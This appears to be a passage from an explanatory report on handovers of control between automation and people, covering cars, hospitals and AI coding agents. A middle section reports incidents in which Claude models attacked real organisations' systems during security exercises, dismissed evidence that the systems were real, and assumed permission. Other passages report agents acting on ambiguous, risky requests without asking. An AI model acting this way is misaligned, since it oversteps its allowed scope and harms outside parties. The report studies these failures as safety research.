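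The harness strongly affected how often agents asked. With one harness, they asked in 26.6% of runs with unclear tasks, compared with 8.5–10.7% with the other three.

An agent should ask more readily when a mistake would do more harm. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested whether agents do this, using 69 kinds of operation on software systems, such as deleting old data, with each request worded in 32 ways. The agents ran without approval prompts and asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the model and harness. They acted almost as often when a mistake would affect shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%).

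Agents asked more often when it was unclear which object the user meant, but not often enough. When the request named the object exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted ended safely and correctly. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", only 8.6% did. Ji and colleagues used mostly small models, so the best current agents may do better.

A question can also come too late to prevent wasted work. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each attempted 100 office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. Their questions came about halfway through the work on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

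### Models that mistook the internet for a simulation

An agent can also misjudge its surroundings. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

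Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) compares how the models behaved when researchers replayed parts of the incidents with what the models had written while working.

| Model | How it described the outside systems | What stopped it, or might have |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | A plain statement that the system was live |
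| An internal research model | Part of a sealed copy of the internet | Recognising a real company, or permission to give up |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | A notice that access was forbidden |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | A working way to abandon the task |

Mythos 5 had enough evidence to recognise that it was on the real internet. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each result in isolation, the copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. It attributed even strong signs to an elaborate simulation.

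A false belief that the internet was not real does not fully explain what Mythos 5 did. At one decision point, researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the evidence. When asked at another point, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the estimate to 1–2% when asked why it was continuing.

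Even the lower estimate should have been enough to stop the model, because attacking a real system does far more harm than abandoning an exercise. Like a car that meets a possible roadblock, the model did not need to determine whether the situation was real before stopping.

In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it relied too much on what the models wrote, and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The replays are good evidence of bias. It is much less certain whether Mythos 5 privately "knew" that the systems were real, because the methods for inspecting its internal state gave only weak evidence.

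Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It usually described the company as real but assumed that it had permission, so more evidence that the company was real made no difference. The model interacted with the company's systems in about 69% of replays. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a firmer instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

Two of the models also lacked a usable fallback. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to abandon it eight times during the run, but the command did not work. The test environment shut down the internal research model's target. In replays where the instructions allowed this model to give up without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering the loss.

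The incidents are a poor guide to how often agents misjudge their surroundings in ordinary work, because they came from unusual tests in which the models were told to attack something and ran without their normal safeguards. Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. These models correctly believed that this version was simulated, so the rates are hard to interpret.

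### How far the comparison with vehicles goes

Users approve agents' actions by habit, much as drivers stop watching a reliable car, because dangerous cases are rare and most checks find nothing. A user who returns after 45 minutes has also lost track of the work, like a remote helper who connects to a car without having seen what happened before. The user may have to work out what the agent has changed and assumed before judging the next command.

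An agent can also lose track of what it is allowed to do. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% if it was three turns old. A person may therefore have to repeat a correct answer.

The comparison with driving fails because the user usually has more time to respond. A car keeps moving while its driver works out what is happening, but an agent waiting for approval can usually pause for an hour without harm, so the user can read the files before answering. A needless question therefore does much less harm than a needless stop in a fast lane, although too many questions will encourage careless approval.

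Unlike a collision, many agent actions can also be undone. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so they can reverse a bad edit. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Claude, Anthropic classified only 0.8% as irreversible.

Even that share can matter over a long task. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent taking 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. In practice, such actions probably cluster in certain jobs, such as sending emails to customers. Pausing can also do harm, such as when an agent stops halfway through moving a live database. Removing the cause of harm does not always remove its effects. A public software repository took down a harmful package from Mythos 5 within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it.

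## Making handovers safer and testing them

A software agent that needs approval can usually wait, but a driver may have only seconds to get ready to take control of a car. Most measures that researchers have tested for cars are therefore meant to save time after the takeover request or to prepare the driver before it.

### Sound, light and vibration

A takeover request can use sound, light or vibration. A driver who is looking elsewhere may miss a light, music can drown out a sound, and thick clothing or a rough road can mask a vibrating seat. Using two of these signals at once makes the driver more likely to notice the request.

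*The Effectiveness of Unimodal and Multimodal Warnings on Drivers’ Response Time* (2025) combines results from 60 articles on driving warnings of all kinds. Compared with no warning, sound shortened response times by 0.98 standard deviations, so a typical driver who heard a warning responded faster than about 84% of drivers without one. Vibration shortened them by 0.77. The estimate for visual warnings was 0.83, but it was so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. Sound and vibration together worked better than either alone, and adding a third channel brought no significant further gain.

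*Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), a meta-analysis of 19 studies of takeover requests, also finds that vibration generally works better than a visual signal, especially when the driver's other task is visual. Drivers often responded faster to vibration in their hands than in the seat.

Leaving out sound seems risky for drivers who can hear. In *Research on Multimodal Human-Machine Interface for Takeover Request of Automated Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and Cui, 2025), 30 people watched a television series in a simulator and took over in response to different combinations of signals. When the request combined an image with vibration, 8 of 28 takeovers failed, compared with 5 of 86 for the three combinations that included sound.

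Deaf drivers need an alternative to audible takeover alerts. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (Chu, Lo and Huang, 2026) tested visual and vibrating alerts on 40 people in a simulator. Takeover time averaged 2.13 s with both signals and about 2.5 s with either alone. At the simulated speed of 60 mph (97 km/h), a car travels roughly 10 m in the time saved. None of the participants reported hearing loss, but half wore earplugs and headphones playing noise, which made no significant difference.

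The content of the alert also mattered. With both signals, a plain red circle and a buzz produced the fastest reactions but also the most abrupt manoeuvres, with an average peak acceleration of 9.1 m/s². Signals that showed which side another car was approaching from slowed the first reaction but reduced the peak to 7.6 m/s². A plain alert is therefore better in an emergency and a more informative one when there is time to spare for the transfer.

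### An early notice before the request

A car can also warn its driver that she may soon have to take over. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond mere take-over requests*, tested this in a simulator with 38 drivers who were playing games on a tablet. Twelve seconds before each pedestrian crossing, a voice said "Please monitor". If pedestrians stepped out, a takeover request followed, with a time budget of 5 s. Otherwise the notice ended and the driver could return to the game. The car can give such a notice using only a map of the crossings, without first detecting a pedestrian.

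With the early notice, drivers were already watching the road in 61 of 68 cases when the takeover request came, compared with 15 of 67 without it. They also had their hands on the wheel 3.02 s sooner and braked 0.44 s sooner. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 6 m in 0.44 s.

In a final run, the system gave the notice but no takeover request, although pedestrians were crossing. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians while watching the road with their hands on the wheel. All three later said they had been relying on the request, which had always come when needed in the earlier runs.

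The early notice can also come in stages. In *When there is no rush to take over* (2026), 32 drivers in a simulator received either a single request to take over or a sequence of information, warning and command as they approached motorway exits. Drivers responded faster and had a lower mental workload with the sequence. The benefits were greatest for women and for drivers who waited for the final command before responding.

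Waiting for the last signal before taking over can be dangerous if that signal comes too late. In *The Sooner the Better*, Epple, Roche and Brandenburg (2018) gave drivers a warning followed by an alarm and let them choose when to take over between the two. Many waited for the alarm, and those who did were more likely to crash. Designers should leave enough time after the last signal for a driver who has ignored the earlier ones to take over safely. It may also help to use the first message to request a specific, immediate action, such as looking at the road.

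### Explaining why control is coming back

A driver who knows why the car is returning control can look for the right hazard. Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, tested explanations on 45 people in a simulator. The automation could not handle sharp curves or fog that cut visibility below 40 m. One group heard only "Take over!", and a second also heard the cause, such as "Thick fog". A third group heard the cause and, after switching the automation back on, heard why the curve or fog was a problem.

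After 13 situations, in eight of which the car issued a request, the car approached a sharp curve and the request failed to come.

| What the group had heard | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|
| Only the request | 7 of 15 |
| Request and cause | 6 of 15 |
| Request, cause and later the reason | 1 of 15 |

Naming the cause made almost no difference to crashes, but explaining the limit seems to have taught drivers to recognise it themselves. Twelve of the 15 drivers in the third group took over before the automation switched off, compared with no more than a third of the drivers in any other group.

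The result probably overstates the benefit on the road. The participants had no other task, so they could see the curve coming, and they had just practised handling the same two limits repeatedly. A driver who was reading while a Level 3 system drove would not see the curve, however well she understood what the car could do.

The evidence for giving explanations during the takeover itself is weaker. In *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, an online study of 225 people, Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021) found that abstract information did not objectively improve participants' awareness of the situation. In *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays*, Chen, Li and Chen (2026) projected the request, its cause and the recommended action onto the view of the road. When these appeared one after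 another, viewers looked around less and rated the display as more usable. But the 21 participants only watched videos, so the study did not test whether they would have driven better.

### Checking the driver first

Driver monitoring uses cameras and other sensors to estimate whether someone is ready to drive. Robohub's *Split-second decisions* (2017) quotes Riender Happee of Delft University of Technology, who suggested that a car with an unready driver could stop in the safety lane instead of handing over. He added that researchers had not yet proved that eye tracking was usable in practice for monitoring drivers. UN Regulation 157 now requires cars to check that a driver is attentive before treating a grip on the wheel as a takeover.

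Monitoring can also change the alert. *When Context Dominates* (2026) cites evidence that alerts adapted to the driver's mental state improve takeovers.

Even a good monitor will block handovers to many drivers who are ready. Suppose the driver is unready in 50 of 1,000 handover requests. A monitor that detects 90% of the unready drivers and wrongly rejects 10% of the others would block 45 unsafe handovers, miss 5 and block 95 safe ones. About two-thirds of the blocked handovers would therefore have been safe. Readiness is also hard to judge from outside, as shown by the three drivers who hit pedestrians while watching the road.

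The car should apply this check only when it starts the handover. A driver who grabs the wheel because the software has missed a lorry needs control immediately, even if she was looking at her phone a second earlier.

### Sharing the steering

Instead of releasing the wheel suddenly, the car can reduce its steering force over a few seconds:

total torque = driver's torque + (1 − a) × automation's torque,

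where a rises from 0 to 1. Suppose that the automation is applying 3 N·m to hold the car in a bend. After a sudden release, the driver has to supply all of it at once. If the release takes three seconds, she takes on 1 N·m per second and can feel how much the bend requires.

Drivers have to get used to the steering again when they take over. In a 2016 test-track experiment at Stanford University, Russell and colleagues changed how strongly the car responded to the wheel before drivers took over. The drivers knew about the change but still needed time to adjust. The evidence that shared steering solves this problem is weaker. Matsuo and colleagues describe a system by Morales-Alvarez and colleagues that pushes the wheel away from obstacles during a takeover. They say it reduces errors but does not tell the driver why she has to take over.

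Shared steering works only while the automation is steering well. If it has not detected an obstacle, the driver has to steer against it to swerve. Partway through the release, she may think the car is still doing all the steering. Under Regulation 157, any sharing would have to end before the automation switches off.

### Regular practice

Drivers can practise taking over, or drive by hand from time to time to keep up their skills. Morgan, Alford and Parkhurst (2016), in *Handover Issues in Autonomous Driving*, discuss both the loss of skill and the danger that new drivers never acquire it. The best direct evidence is about training. Matsuo and colleagues cite an experiment in which teaching people the system's limits made their first takeovers faster and more successful. In another, simulator training helped people decide whether they needed to take over. Both studies suggest that people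 soon forget what they learned.

Manual practice also has a cost if the automation drives more safely than people do. If driving by hand were five times as dangerous per hour, a rule that drivers do it 10% of the time would raise total crashes by 40%:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4.

Practising on quiet roads reduces this drawback but does little to prepare drivers for emergencies. Low-altitude exercises likewise did not prepare the pilots of Air France 447 for theirs. Airlines can regularly send their pilots to a simulator, but carmakers have little control over what owners practise.

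### Structured handovers in hospitals

Some of the best evidence that a better handover prevents harm comes from doctors changing shifts. Under a checklist called I-PASS, the outgoing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarizes the case, lists what needs doing, and explains what to watch for and how to respond. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back.

In 2014 Starmer and colleagues published a study of I-PASS in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It covered 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals, before and after junior doctors received training in the method.

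| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

Spoken handovers took about as long as before, 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals.

The study had no control group, so other improvements at the hospitals could explain part of the change. Unpreventable harm stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that the later patients were simply healthier. The programme also included workshops, observation and feedback, so the checklist alone may achieve less.

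The method should work well for shift changes in plants. At Texas City, a structured handover would have covered the unfinished steps of the start-up, and having the incoming operator repeat the log entry back might have exposed their misunderstanding of it. A software agent returning unfinished work could also list what it has changed, what remains to be done and what it has assumed, although the study did not test handovers from machines.

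A handover procedure that relies on a two-minute spoken summary, repeated back by the listener, is poorly suited to a takeover request on a motorway. A driver with 7 seconds to take over has no time for either step, and the car can't easily check whether she has understood. Only a planned transfer, such as one before an exit, leaves time for even a shortened version.

### Designs that never depend on a quick takeover

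Some engineers would remove the need for quick takeovers rather than try to improve them. The Federal Highway Administration's *Precursor Systems Analyses of Automated Highway Systems* (1995) examined plans for American motorways on which cars would drive themselves. It concluded that such a system "cannot be designed to rely on" drivers to counter malfunctions, because people would be free to read a newspaper. Experiments in which people did not always take over as required led Happee to a similar view, that the technology must always be ready to resolve the situation itself.

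This approach requires more equipment. The 1995 study recommended backups for 11 of 26 major parts of the system, and three levels of backup for one of them. According to the study, help from drivers would still raise the road's capacity, lower its running costs and let more trips finish without outside help, so it gave drivers tasks that were not urgent. For example, after a faulty car had stopped itself in the breakdown lane, the driver could usually take it to the next exit.

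A car can still prompt the driver to take over without depending on a response. If it reaches a limit every 50 hours and drivers take over in time in 98% of cases, it stops only once every 2,500 hours, instead of every 50. However, it can operate only where it can reach safety by itself, which may exclude narrow roads, bad weather or, for Waymo's cars at present, freeways.

The case against relying on people to take over is strong when they have only seconds to react, as in DEKRA's test of a silent failure. It is much weaker when the car can announce a planned transfer minutes ahead and cancel it if the driver does not respond.

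### Which transitions to test

Testers can start by listing every mode and every possible change from one mode to another. Switching from automated to manual driving is a different event from switching back, so each direction counts separately. A system with n modes therefore has up to n × (n − 1) possible changes, or up to 90 for ten modes.

Suppose the designers permit 35 of the 90 changes. Testers have to check that those 35 work and that the car blocks the other 55. Model checking can search the same list for sequences of changes that would leave a driver mistaken about the mode.

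Testers also need to inject faults, which means deliberately causing failures to see how the system responds. Many tests do this while the machine is in a steady mode, but some problems appear only during a transition.

| When the fault occurs | Example | What testers check |
|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | A camera fails as the car nears an exit | The request still comes in time |
| During it | The sensor that measures the driver's steering freezes | Somebody is steering throughout |
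| After it | The car loses power to a display 20 s later | The driver still knows that she is in control |

Testers should vary the timing, because a tenth of a second can matter, as in the missed altitude that Rushby analysed. They should also vary the receiving side's starting state, because mismatched console levers led to the Predator B crash.

Tests should continue well after the transfer of control. Morgan and colleagues cite a simulator experiment in which drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering, so a test that ends at the driver's first deliberate input would miss most of the recovery.

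Even a modest plan can require thousands of tests. For example, testing 20 faults at three moments in each of 35 permitted transitions takes 2,100 tests, and varying the weather, speed or driver adds more.

### Finding unsafe commands with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, helps testers decide what to look for. Analysts first name the accidents they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who commands what and what feedback comes back. They then ask how each command could be unsafe:

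- nobody gives it when it is needed;
- somebody gives it when it is harmful;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or lasts too long.

The command "release the steering to the driver" is unsafe if, for example, the car carries it out in a bend when the driver has touched the wheel but is not yet steering. The hazard is that nobody is steering a moving car.

The analysts next ask why this could happen. It could happen even if every component worked as designed. For example, the driver's knee may have pushed the wheel as she reached for her phone, and the software may have registered the force as a deliberate input. Or she may have put a hand on the wheel to get ready, believing that the car would keep steering until she pressed a button.

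The car must therefore keep steering until it detects sustained steering from a driver who is looking at the road, and it must clearly alert her when it stops steering. One test is to have someone press a knee against the wheel in a bend.

Traditional methods focus more on broken parts. The Federal Highway Administration study used fault trees, which start from an accident and trace it back to the failures that could cause it. It also listed what the driver, car and road had to do at each stage of a trip and considered what would happen if any of these functions were missing. STPA also considers commands that are given but wrong for the situation. It still depends on analysts thinking of that situation, and it does not estimate how often the unsafe command would occur.

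### What 300 successful tests can prove

If a handover fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence, testers set this chance to 5%. For 300 trials,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994,

or about 1%. A shortcut for large n is 3 ÷ n.

A fleet that issued 100,000 takeover requests a day could therefore pass all 300 tests and still have about 1,000 failures a day. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

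The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If 30 people each take over ten times, and a person who succeeds once nearly always succeeds again, the test gives little more information than 30 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then close to 10%. Strictly, testers also have to restart the count after a software update that could affect handovers.

Testers can learn more from each trial by recording how much time was left before a crash, because a pass/fail result doesn't show that a driver avoided one by only 0.2 s. They can also deliberately test difficult conditions, but to estimate the failure rate in ordinary driving from those results, they need to know how common the conditions are.

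### From the simulator to the road

Most experiments on takeovers use simulators, which can repeat a dangerous situation exactly without hurting anyone. Morgan and colleagues found that earlier studies often used experienced, high-mileage drivers and included a single handover near the end.

Newer studies also have biases. Wang and colleagues invited only people who had slept at least eight hours and drunk no alcohol in the previous day. They also excluded six takeovers as errors, including at least one in which the participant failed to take over. Chu and colleagues used only genuine takeover requests, whereas a real driver may have learned to expect false alarms. In the study by Lu and colleagues, one participant deliberately hit a pedestrian to find out whether the car would brake by itself.

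These biases can have opposite effects. Expecting a request makes people faster, while the lack of real danger can make them slower or more careless. Simulator results are therefore a poor basis for an exact time budget or crash rate. Comparisons between two alerts in the same simulator are more trustworthy, because the artificial setting affects both. Even these comparisons can mislead, such as when a seat vibration that is obvious in the laboratory can't be felt on a rough road.

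A test track adds real motion and a real car, but people still know the test is staged and may not take a hazard seriously, as in DEKRA's experiment. On ordinary roads, researchers can see how people behave when tired, bored or used to the system, but can't create hazards and may wait years for enough real ones.

Researchers could link results from the three settings by measuring the same harmless event in each, such as a planned takeover before a motorway exit. The drivers, instructions and controls would have to match, unlike in Eriksson's comparison of a simulator with a Tesla. If the simulator correctly predicted how long the slowest drivers took on the road, researchers would have more reason to trust it for emergencies they cannot stage on real roads.
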